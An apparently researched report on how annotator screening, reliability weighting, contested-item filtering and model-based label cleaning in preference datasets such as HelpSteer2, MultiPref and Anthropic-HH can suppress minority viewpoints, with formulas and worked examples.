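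The other kind of spammer always gave the most common answer in the dataset. In DICES-350, MACE identified all of these spammers, while kappa and CrowdTruth failed. In the MTurk survey, all three methods did worse than removing nobody. Most of the survey's questions had the same most common answer, so a spammer who always chose it appeared to be right on most of them.

Kappa exposed the spammer in the eleven-person example but failed in DICES-350, possibly because the study had many identical spammers. Two people who both always say "no" agree 100% of the time and would also agree 100% of the time by chance, so kappa becomes 0/0. The result depends on how the software handles that case.

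The study covers only two datasets, neither of which consists of preference pairs, and it didn't train any models on the filtered labels. The datasets' creators identified spammers from attention checks, information such as working time, and partly from the labels the annotators gave, so some of the 19 and 40 people marked as spammers may have been honest annotators with unusual views. The study also measures variation in general, not the loss of particular viewpoints. If a filter removed equal numbers of very strict and very permissive annotators, the mean ratings would barely move. The results show that these filters remove many honest annotators and distort the labels, but not which viewpoints lose the most representation.

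### How common agreement-based screening is

Fleisig and colleagues call filtering by labelling behaviour "common practice", but the survey of dataset papers they cite, by Klie and colleagues, only partly supports this. In the survey, 39 papers (13%) reported removing annotators, and some of these did so after someone had inspected the work by hand. Only one paper used MACE, to filter out spammers, and two used the Dawid-Skene method. The true figures may be higher, since Klie and colleagues could count only what the papers mentioned, and 45% mentioned no step to improve quality after labelling.

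A more common practice, reported in 26% of papers, was to admit only crowdworkers who had completed enough tasks or had a high enough share of their work accepted. Klie and colleagues cite research that found no clear relation between such thresholds and quality. If earlier clients rejected a worker's answers for differing from the majority's, those rejections would make the worker less likely to meet the acceptance threshold for the next job.

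Developers can also use agreement to decide whom to hire. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors partly on how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff of 75%. If the researchers in the eleven-person example shared the majority's view, this criterion alone would reject the dissenters, at 50% agreement, and accept the spammer, at 80%. InstructGPT's actual screening did not visibly narrow the contractors' range of opinion.

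### Reducing an annotator's weight instead

Klie and colleagues found few papers that weighted annotators by estimated reliability. Newer methods use such weights when training language models. The weights reduce the influence of annotators rated less reliable without removing them.

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version, originally called LCPO. It assumes that each preference pair has one correct label and that each annotator gives that label with probability η, the annotator's reliability. Neither the correct labels nor the reliabilities are known, so the method uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the correct labels from the reliabilities and the reliabilities from the correct labels.

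In the expectation step, a program calculates the probability w that a label is correct:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Here p is the language model's current probability that the annotator chose the better answer. In the maximization step, the program trains the model with these weights and sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels.

Suppose the eleven annotators had judged ten preference pairs with the same pattern of labels, and the model already gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.8 on every pair. Everyone starts with a reliability of 0.9, the paper's default. A label that matches the majority gets a weight of 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or 0.97. A label that departs from it gets 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69. Averaging each person's ten weights gives these new reliabilities:

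- majority annotators: 0.97
- spammer: (8 × 0.97 + 2 × 0.69)/10 = 0.92
- dissenters: (5 × 0.97 + 5 × 0.69)/10 = 0.83

After one round, the spammer's estimated reliability has risen and the dissenters' has fallen. If the model's probabilities stayed at 0.8, further rounds would raise the spammer's reliability to 1, because a perfectly reliable annotator would also match an 80% prediction 80% of the time. The dissenters' reliability would settle at 0.5.

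At 0.5, the formula reduces to w = p, so the training target for a dissenter's label (w) is what the model already predicts (p). All twenty of the dissenters' labels would still be in the dataset, but they would have no more influence than if the developer had deleted them. Below 0.5, a label counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

In practice the model changes during training, and the method updates reliabilities in small steps, so the numbers would differ. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the annotators' true reliabilities if the model's probabilities are already correct. When they added known amounts of artificial noise to copies of a dataset, the estimates closely matched the true values. But random noise is the easy case, and they did not test an annotator who consistently held a different view. Because they assume a single correct label, such a person would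 count as unreliable.

### What the weighted methods improved

Cao and colleagues claim that their method makes training more robust to errors. They evaluated it mainly on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-4 model. When they trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with DPO, their method raised the win rate adjusted for answer length from 28.5% to 35.5%. Label smoothing, a simpler method that treats every label as slightly uncertain no matter who gave it, did better on this measure in two of eight comparisons.

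The main datasets did not record who gave each label, so the researchers treated all labels as the work of one virtual annotator. A label's weight then depends only on whether it fits what the model already predicts. Some labels that received very low weights were plainly wrong. In one case, the prompt asked for a single category number, and the answer marked as better gave the number and then added a long list of unrelated examples.

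The researchers also used MultiPref, a public dataset of preference pairs from 227 identified annotators. The adjusted win rate for Llama-3-8B, another small open model, rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. Most annotators had estimated reliabilities near 1, but some had much lower estimates. Cao and colleagues call these low-reliability annotators noisy and describe their labels as "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences". That description fits people who share a minority viewpoint at least as well as people who make random mistakes.

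*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which builds on the Dawid-Skene method. For each annotator, RGPO estimates a table of how likely they are to give each label (A is better, B is better, or a tie) for each possible true preference. The annotator's reliability score is their average probability of giving the correct label across the three true preferences. If the eleven annotators were scored this way, with two labels instead of three and the majority's answers as the truth, the dissenters and the spammer would both score 0.5, because the dissenters match the majority half the time on each kind of item, while the spammer always matches it on one kind and never on the other.

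RGPO then treats the pairs in two ways. If the most probable true preference is a tie, it deletes the pair. Otherwise it keeps the estimated preference as the label and weights the pair by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. The measure of agreement is s = 1 − H, where H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, and the weight is

(tanh(s) + 1)/2

In the seven-to-three split over the teenager's private messages, if all ten annotators have the same reliability, s is 0.12 and the pair gets a weight of 0.56, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair. Training still pushes the model towards A, but less strongly than after an ordinary majority vote. If the three dissenters have half the reliability of the others, the weight rises to 0.66 because the disagreement appears smaller.

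The deletions are substantial. RGPO produced ties on 29% of MultiPref's pairs, compared with 12% for a simple vote, an increase of 1,753 pairs. In a version of HelpSteer2 with individual annotations, the share of ties rose from 12% to 32%. Most of the measured benefit came from this first stage. When Llama-3-8B was trained with DPO on MultiPref, its adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 37.5% with the estimated labels and deletions alone, and to 38.3% when the weights were added.

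Huang and colleagues conclude that RGPO brings models closer to human preferences. The gains were widespread, but with Qwen2.5-7B and DPO on MultiPref, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. They also compared RGPO with a filter that removed labels whose annotators had said they were unsure or guessing, regardless of whether other annotators agreed. For Llama-3-8B, this filter achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard, but a much smaller share on AlpacaEval 2.

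The reliability scores are weak evidence of how reliable individual annotators are. In MultiPref, the lowest scores belonged mainly to annotators who had labelled very few items. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated all the labels listed first as one annotator's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. RGPO still improved most results on this dataset, so those gains may not come from identifying unreliable individuals.

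Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their conference summary that "different people may have different standards" and say the estimated preference is not meant to represent a single objectively correct answer. In their examples, however, factual questions get high weights, while creative writing and subjective advice get low ones. Neither team measured the effect on minority opinion. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard compare models on general requests and do not test whether a trained model can still predict the choices of the discounted annotators.

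MultiPref records which annotator gave each label, so researchers could first check whether annotators with low reliability scores agree with one another more often than chance predicts. If they do, random mistakes could not explain their labels. These annotators might share a viewpoint or just a bad habit, and someone would have to read their work to find out which.

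## Removing contested items and outlying labels

A developer can also keep all its annotators and remove only outlying labels or items on which the annotators disagree. The chip company NVIDIA did both when it built its HelpSteer datasets, and published the rules it used.

### The rules behind HelpSteer2

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a dataset for training reward models. About 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI, scored answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The filter uses one of these, helpfulness:

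1. Three annotators score the answer.
2. If their scores differ by more than 2 points, two more annotators score it.
3. The three scores closest to one another stay, and the other two go.
4. If the remaining scores for either answer to a prompt still differ by more than 2 points, the prompt and both answers go.

Answers had 3.41 annotators on average, so about a fifth of them needed the two extra people.

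In the pair about the teenager's private messages, answer A advises parents not to read them. Suppose three annotators give it 4, 3 and 1. Because these scores span 3 points, two more annotators score it, and they give it 4 and 0. The filter keeps the three closest scores, 4, 4 and 3, and drops the 1 and the 0. The average rises from 2.4 to 3.7, and everyone left in the data seems to like the answer.

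The rule compares scores rather than preferences, so it can also remove annotators who are merely strict. An annotator who scores answer A 1 and answer B 0 has the same preference as a colleague who scores them 4 and 3, but is still an outlier on both answers.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that squares the gap between two scores, so a 4-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a 1-point one. For helpfulness, kappa started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines and kept only the three scores closest to each other, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators whom it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others. Dropping the samples that were still in dispute, about 10% of the total, raised it to 0.791. In all, NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of the annotations.

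The two numerical rules account for less than half of that loss. Removing two scores from a fifth of the answers discards about 12% of the annotations, and dropping 10% of the samples brings the total to about 21%. If the average of 3.41 covers everything the annotators submitted, most of the excluded labels were removed for other reasons, such as Scale AI's reviews of individual work. The paper gives no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of these labels were dissenting judgements.

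The last rule also affects fewer answers than it seems to. Any five scores between 0 and 4 include three within 2 points of each other, so an answer with five scores can't fail the test on its own. Those three are the lowest scores if the middle score is 2 or less, and the highest otherwise. The dropped samples must have had fewer than five usable scores, or the team chose the same three annotators for both answers.

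Wang and colleagues filtered the data because they found in early tests that agreement between annotators was crucial for training, and they worried that noisy scores would make it harder for the model to learn what makes an answer better. They acknowledge that annotators may also differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", so they knowingly accepted that the filter could remove sincere opinions. They chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between removing noise and keeping data. They consider most of the five attributes objective, but warn that an all-American group of annotators may have introduced biases.

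### Filtering preferences instead of scores

The HelpSteer2 annotators also compared the two answers directly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these labels, which run from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no label for a tie. The team kept the three most similar labels for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which these still differed by more than 2. For example, if a pair had the labels −3, −1, 2 and 3, the team would keep the last three, which span 4 points, and so drop the pair. The team then averaged the remaining labels for each pair, rounded the result, and excluded the 22% of pairs that came out at 0.

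Together, these rules remove every pair on which the remaining annotators disagree about which answer is better. Three labels with both positive and negative numbers can pass the 2-point limit only if each is −1 or 1. Their average is then −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to 0, so the pair is removed. The training set therefore contains only choices that were unanimous among the remaining annotators, although many of the annotators who judged those pairs may have chosen the other answer.

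*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scale and limit to a new dataset, labelled by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. The team again kept the three labels that agreed most. They dropped pairs with a spread above 2 on the grounds that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. Subjectivity was therefore itself a reason to drop an item, whereas in HelpSteer2 the loss of subjective judgements was a side effect of removing noise. The released dataset has over 40,000 pairs, including those that average 0, but the team left these out when training reward models.

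HelpSteer3-Preference also excludes any pair that at least one annotator marked as "neither response is valid". The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, on which the later ones build, reserve this label for serious failures, such as two wrong answers to a factual question. But an annotator who finds both answers morally unacceptable might also use it, and excluding the pair would then discard the other annotators' labels for it too.

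### What happens to a minority of a given size

Suppose 80% of a large pool of annotators would give an answer 4 points for helpfulness and 20% would give it 1. Assume that nobody makes mistakes and that the developer picks annotators independently of their views. Under HelpSteer2's rules, the three closest scores all come from whichever side has at least three of the five places. If q is the minority's share of the pool, the probability that its scores survive is

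P = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

The three terms cover the cases in which the minority has three, four or five places. For q = 0.2 they add up to 0.058. Stopping after three annotators when they agree does not change this total, because three places are already a majority of five.

| Minority's share of annotators | Its share of the remaining labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 16.3% |
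| 40% | 31.7% |

When the minority gets three places, the filter removes the majority's scores instead, so the filtered data never includes both views of the same answer. Over many such answers, filtering raises the average score from 3.4 to about 3.8.

A majority vote among five people would reduce the minority's influence just as much without any filter. But in HelpSteer2 the loss comes from the filter, because the dataset averages scores and would otherwise have given 20% of the annotators 20% of the influence.

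The result depends on the gap between the two sides. If the minority gave the answer 2 points instead of 1, the first three scores would never differ by more than 2, and all of them would stay. Mistakes would also change the numbers. So would earlier screening, because the minority starts with a smaller share if the developer has already dismissed annotators who often disagree with the rest. The calculation also treats each answer separately. A group that makes up 20% of annotators may agree with the majority on most questions and lose its labels only on the few where it differs.

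### Why higher agreement doesn't prove higher quality

Keeping only matching labels raises agreement even if the labels contain no information. If five annotators each choose between answers A and B by tossing a coin, at least three of their labels match, so a developer who keeps three matching labels for each pair of answers raises kappa from about 0 to 1.

HelpSteer2-Preference shows the size of this effect in real labels. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 after keeping the three most similar labels and dropping pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.878 after also excluding pairs that averaged 0, without any annotator reconsidering a judgement. HelpSteer3-Preference reached 0.890, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the same kind of filtering and partly to stricter recruitment and quality control. The first increase in HelpSteer2, from 0.465 to 0.706, is harder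 to interpret because clearer guidelines may have reduced mistakes.

A better test is whether a model trained on the filtered labels performs better. Wang and colleagues checked this for HelpSteer2-Preference with RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should give the better of two answers a higher score. A model trained on the filtered data scored 93.7%. When they put back the samples whose labels were widely spread, the score fell to 92.7%, and when they also used all the labels for each sample instead of the three closest together, it fell to 92.3%.

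This suggests that filtering helped, but the outlying labels accounted for only 0.4 points of the difference. Removing 42 prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark lowered the score by the same amount. Each RewardBench task also has one answer that is treated as better, such as the correct solution to a maths problem, so the benchmark can measure the benefit of removing mistakes. It isn't designed to measure the harm of losing a minority's view on a question with no agreed answer.

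### What annotators disagree about

The extent to which filtering removes minority viewpoints depends on what the contested items contain. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the unfiltered HelpSteer2 annotations, which they could access because some of the dataset's creators took part in the study. They also used MultiPref, in which four annotators judged each pair of answers. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref diverged.

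The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have more than one cause, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
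| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or nonsensical output | 14% | 24% |

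Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, and that the most common causes are style and unclear prompts. The categories involve some judgement. When three of the researchers classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6.

Many of these disagreements have little to do with values. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, and one answer described the server while the other imitated its command line. In either case, neither answer is better until the user explains what they wanted, so dropping the pair seems more reasonable than training on a narrow majority. Annotators who consistently prefer short answers share a minority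 viewpoint in the sense used here, but losing it matters less than losing a view about what is safe or right.

The two zeros for HelpSteer2 partly result from how NVIDIA collected the data. Annotators had to flag unsafe content, such as harmful requests and stereotypes, and the team excluded it. This would have removed many disputes about values before anyone measured agreement. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a dataset that Anthropic collected to study harmful requests, where such disputes are common. One prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects the idea, and the other makes suggestions.

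The percentages describe diverging pairs in general, not the smaller set of samples that NVIDIA dropped, which had wider score gaps. They are still the best available evidence of what such a filter removes.

### Whether models recognise a divided question

Dropping contested items would do less harm if models could recognise a divided question without having seen many examples. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models can't do this even when the training data includes such questions. They trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's scores from the annotators' combined ratings. On average, its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one and by 0.86 points when most called it a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the difference was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie. When Bradley-Terry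 models were trained on every individual label, the gap between their scores was slightly worse than chance at identifying strongly divided pairs.

LLM judges, language models that compare answers in place of a person, had a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When people disagreed about whether the model should comply or refuse, the judge chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

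This bias can penalise developers who train their models to refuse whenever some people would consider a request unsafe. In WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their own model rated most divisive. In 21 of these, the dispute was about whether to comply, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the answer that complied. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from such benchmarks. That would end the unfair penalty, but the benchmarks would no longer measure how models handle these requests.

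### When psychiatrists disagree about suicide

Disagreements about values may make up a small share of contested items but still involve the most serious questions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated every answer on a five-point scale for each of eight criteria.

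The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings due to differences between the answers rather than the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight criteria, and on a common scale values below 0.40 count as poor.

Jafari and colleagues report that raters disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Ratings lay an average of 0.598 points from the mean for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). However, the figure was slightly higher, at 0.602, for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small for a five-point scale, and most of these disagreements are too narrow to exceed HelpSteer2's 2-point limit.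 But the most contested answers mainly concerned severe cases of suicidal thoughts and self-harm, so a developer who dropped the most contested items would remove many of those answers first.

In interviews, the psychiatrists gave different reasons for their ratings. One considered first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer might make a person close the chat and not seek help again. The third paid most attention to the user's culture and circumstances and gave the lowest ratings overall.

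The psychiatrists differed most on how clearly an answer should state the limits of AI. The third gave a high rating only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and therefore gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. The first accepted an answer that didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the first rated 4. Careless mistakes would not produce such a regular pattern. HelpSteer2's rule would keep both the 4 and the 2, but their average of 3 matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

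One objection is that the criteria were too vague, and *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) provides some support for this. Clinicians rated chatbot conversations about suicide risk on different criteria, such as whether the chatbot had checked for suicidal thoughts, and their agreement was about 0.77. The two studies used different material and measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but experts evidently can agree about suicide risk when the questions are specific enough. A rule that every answer must mention that the user is talking to an AI would also have helped the three psychiatrists agree, but only because the rule would have adopted the third one's view.

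The study used only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how common each view is. Each of them rated every answer only once, so Jafari and colleagues couldn't measure how much of the disagreement came from momentary slips. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a high score for harm is good or bad, so it is unclear whether the strictest psychiatrist considered the answers more dangerous than the others did.

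In general chat data, most contested items probably concern length, format or unclear requests, so dropping them removes few views about values. But a filter that measures only the size of a disagreement treats a dispute about the length of an answer the same as one about how to respond to a suicidal person. The 10% of samples that HelpSteer2 lost at the last step could therefore be a minor or a serious loss, depending on which questions they contained.

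## Letting AI models decide which labels are wrong

Filters that look for disagreement need several labels for the same item, but most public preference datasets have only one label per pair. A developer can instead have an AI model compare the two answers. If the model picks the one that the annotator rejected, a program treats the human label as an error. This method is inexpensive enough for datasets with millions of pairs, but it keeps only the labels that match the model's choices.

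### How a model detects a suspect label

One way to detect wrong labels is to have an LLM judge score both answers. The order of the answers can influence the scores, so Yeh and Li randomized it when they tested this method with GPT-4o.

Another detector uses a reward model's scores. The reward gap of a labelled pair is

r(chosen) − r(rejected)

In 2024, Binghai Wang and colleagues proposed a method in which the developer trains several reward models on the same dataset that needs cleaning. For each pair of answers, the developer calculates the gap between each model's score for the preferred answer and its score for the rejected one, then averages the gaps across models. A negative gap means that the model scores the rejected answer higher. The developer then treats a fixed percentage of pairs with the lowest average gaps, such as 10% or 30%, as mislabeled. Because the developer chooses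 the percentage, the method flags pairs even in a dataset with no labeling errors.

A developer can also let a committee of ready-made reward models vote on each label. A model votes against the label if it scores the rejected answer higher than the preferred one. A strict rule flags the label only if every model votes against it, and a looser rule flags it if more than half do. Yeh and Li chose six models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, so their majority rule needed four votes.

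These detectors can flag honest labels even when the model behind them is accurate. In the seven-to-three split over the teenager's private messages, the best-fitting reward model correctly predicts that three in ten people will choose B, and it scores A 0.85 points higher. Each label for A therefore has a reward gap of +0.85, and each label for B has a gap of −0.85. If these ten labels were the whole dataset, a filter that removed the 30% of labels with the lowest gaps would delete exactly the three labels for B.

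In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) kept pairs whose two answers got very different scores, whichever answer the annotator chose. Their filter therefore treats labels for A and B alike and mostly drops close calls, much like a filter for contested items. GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each. Its judgments matched the human labels less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest score gaps, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest.

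Models trained after this filtering did better when GPT-4 compared their answers with the dataset's own preferred answers. For Llama-2-7B, a small open model, the win rate rose from 80% to 90% when the team kept 60% of the pairs. The three models tested did best when the team kept 40% to 60%. Lin and colleagues suggest that stricter filtering worked less well because the reward model then learned "a relatively simplified preference". Filtering had little effect on the reward models' accuracy in predicting human choices, but it made their predictions more confident.

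### Deleting a label or reversing it

Once a detector has flagged a pair, the developer can delete it or flip its label. Suppose a share m of the labels on some kind of question expresses a minority viewpoint, and the filter catches a fraction d of these labels and no others. The minority's share of the labels becomes

after removal: m(1 − d)/(1 − md)

after flipping: m(1 − d)

Suppose 20 of 100 labels express the minority viewpoint and the filter flags 10 of them as wrong. Removing those 10 leaves 10 minority labels out of 90, or 11.1%. Flipping them leaves 10 out of 100, or 10%, because the flipped labels now support the majority.

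| Minority's original share (m) | Fraction caught (d) | Share after removal | Share after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 90% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 50% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| 40% | 90% | 6.3% | 4.0% |

The fraction of labels the filter catches matters more than what is done with them. But flipping labels also falsifies the dataset, which now records ten annotators as preferring answers that they rejected.

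Real filters catch some majority labels too. If they catch a fraction f of those, the minority's share after removal is

m(1 − d)/(1 − md − (1 − m)f)

The minority therefore loses ground only if d is larger than f.

Some training methods weaken or reverse a label depending on how likely it seems to be wrong. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) assume that all annotators share one underlying intention, but that distraction or tampering sometimes reverses their labels. Their method estimates the probability ε that each pair's label was reversed. A label counts for less as ε rises and has no influence at 0.5. Above 0.5, training can push the model towards the answer the annotator rejected.

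If 20% of annotators choose B and the method estimates the error rate ε at 0.1, the best fit is that (0.2 − 0.1)/(1 − 2 × 0.1), or 12.5%, really prefer B. If it estimates ε at 0.2, the best fit is that nobody does, and the method attributes all the dissent to corrupted labels. The same formula separates error from dissent in repeated labels. Here, however, a small model infers the error rate from the length of the two answers, how predictable their wording is and how far apart their scores are, none of which shows whether an annotator meant what they chose.

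### Evidence that flagged labels are real mistakes

The best evidence for cleaning comes from researchers who looked at the flagged labels. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) applied eight high-ranking reward models to Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset with one part on helpfulness and another on harmlessness. For each pair of responses, they counted how many models agreed with the human label.

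| Models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

More than a quarter of the labels had support from three models or fewer. The share was 21% for helpfulness labels and 39% for harmlessness labels, where people's values are more likely to differ.

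The researchers then drew 40 pairs from each of the four groups and had three new annotators judge them. The annotators could also rate both answers as good or both as bad, and they explained their choices. Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliable labels from these explanations. The table compares pairs where no model agreed with the original label to pairs where the new annotators disagreed with each other.

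| Source of unreliability | No model agreed | New annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake by the original annotator | 64% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good answer | 6% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 4% |

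Some of the original labels are obviously wrong, and protecting minority viewpoints does not require developers to keep them. For example, one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the label favoured an answer that advised asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

Yeh and colleagues' 64% covers only the pairs for which both the eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label. The percentages are consistent with a total of 33 such pairs, 21 of them clear mistakes. If that is the total, the team confirmed mistakes in about half of the 40 pairs it sampled. Even so, a unanimous vote by eight models is a useful sign of error. Among the pairs that divided the new annotators, by contrast, 94% of the cases came from subjective questions or different criteria and thresholds.

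Yeh and colleagues used these findings to design Source-Aware Cleaning, which has three rules:

- If no model agrees with the label, flip it.
- If one to three models agree and the pair is about harmlessness, remove it, because both answers are often bad.
- Keep everything else, including helpfulness questions on which the models are divided.

The last rule preserves subjective disagreement by design. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o compared the answers of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on the cleaned data and the other on the original data. The version trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time, the best result among the cleaning methods in the study.

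The method protects dissent about helpfulness better than dissent about harm. Its second rule deletes 31% of the harmlessness pairs, or about 8% of the whole dataset. The most common problem with these pairs is that both answers are bad, but some must also contain sincere disagreement about which answer is more harmful. The rule only counts votes, so it can't distinguish between the two cases.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

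In *Clean First, Align Later* (NeurIPS 2025), Yeh and Li later tested 13 data-cleaning methods on four datasets, using a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Eight of the methods use the detectors described above to remove suspect comparisons or flip their labels. The other five use heuristics, such as keeping prompts that cover many topics. Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and compared the result with the same model trained on the original data.

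A reward model that was not used in the cleaning scored the trained models' answers. GPT-4o also compared answers to 200 test prompts to give a win-tie rate, the share of comparisons that the model trained on cleaned data won or tied. Removing labels by majority vote gave the highest average reward on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Reward, no cleaning | Reward, majority-vote removal | Reward, majority-vote flipping | Win-tie rate, removal |
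|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 70.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 65.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 77.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 75.0% |

The advantage also held with other training algorithms. Across eight algorithms and the four datasets, majority-vote removal raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases.

Most other methods did worse. Of the 52 method-dataset combinations, 30 had a lower average reward than no cleaning. Win-tie rates make the methods look better because they count ties as successes. If two equally good models tied on 30% of prompts and split the rest evenly, each would have a win-tie rate of 65%, the same as majority-vote removal achieved on UltraFeedback.

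Removal generally beat flipping, with a higher average reward in 16 of 20 comparisons across the five detectors that came in both versions. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the committee flagged and 50 that it kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any details about the products. Neither answer to such a prompt is worth learning from, so deleting the pair helps but flipping the label doesn't. Some of the flagged labels were also correct, and flipping made them wrong. Much of the benefit of removal may therefore come from dropping bad prompts, so it is little evidence of whether the annotators made mistakes.

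The researchers also varied how much data two of the methods removed, from 10% to 40%, and concluded that the best amount is between 20% and 30%. The reward-gap filter's results were less consistent. Its highest average reward came at 30% for Anthropic-HH, 10% for UltraFeedback, 20% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 40% for HelpSteer2, and on UltraFeedback every amount was worse than no cleaning. A developer who followed the researchers' conclusion would delete a fifth or more of the labels without good evidence that so many were wrong.

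PrefCleanBench can't show how many of the deleted labels were wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge that preference data has no ground truth, so they could not measure how often a filter flags good labels (the false positive rate). Without that rate, nobody can calculate d or f for these filters, or tell whether they remove more labels from one viewpoint than from another.

Other models also scored the results. If the scoring model favours the same kinds of responses as the committee, a model trained only on labels the committee approved will score well even if the deleted labels were sincere. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human judgements on 50 prompts and report high agreement. This supports using GPT-4o as a stand-in for typical human judgement, but it can't show whether filtering removed unusual preferences.

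### Automatic curation of 40 million pairs

The company Skywork AI has applied such filters on a much larger scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used a two-stage process to select 26 million for training a family of reward models.

In the first stage, fewer than 20 annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper, checked labels with the help of search engines and language models. LLM judges labelled further pairs, guided by similar examples that people had checked. This stage covered about a million pairs and produced two reward models. The team trained the "gold" model only on labels that people had verified, and it trained the "best" model on the LLM judges' labels.

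The second stage processed tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. If the best model agreed with a pair's existing label, even slightly, the pair could stay without further checks. If it disagreed, LLM judges decided. A further rule kept a pair only if its label matched the gold model's choice and also the choice of the best model, the LLM judges, or both. This rule removed any pair whose label differed from the gold model's choice, even if the best model and every LLM judge chose that label.

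About 14 million pairs were discarded, and the standard Skywork models don't train on them. For one experimental model, the team flipped labels among these pairs and added the pairs back. That model averaged 88.6 on seven reward model benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the same model trained without them.

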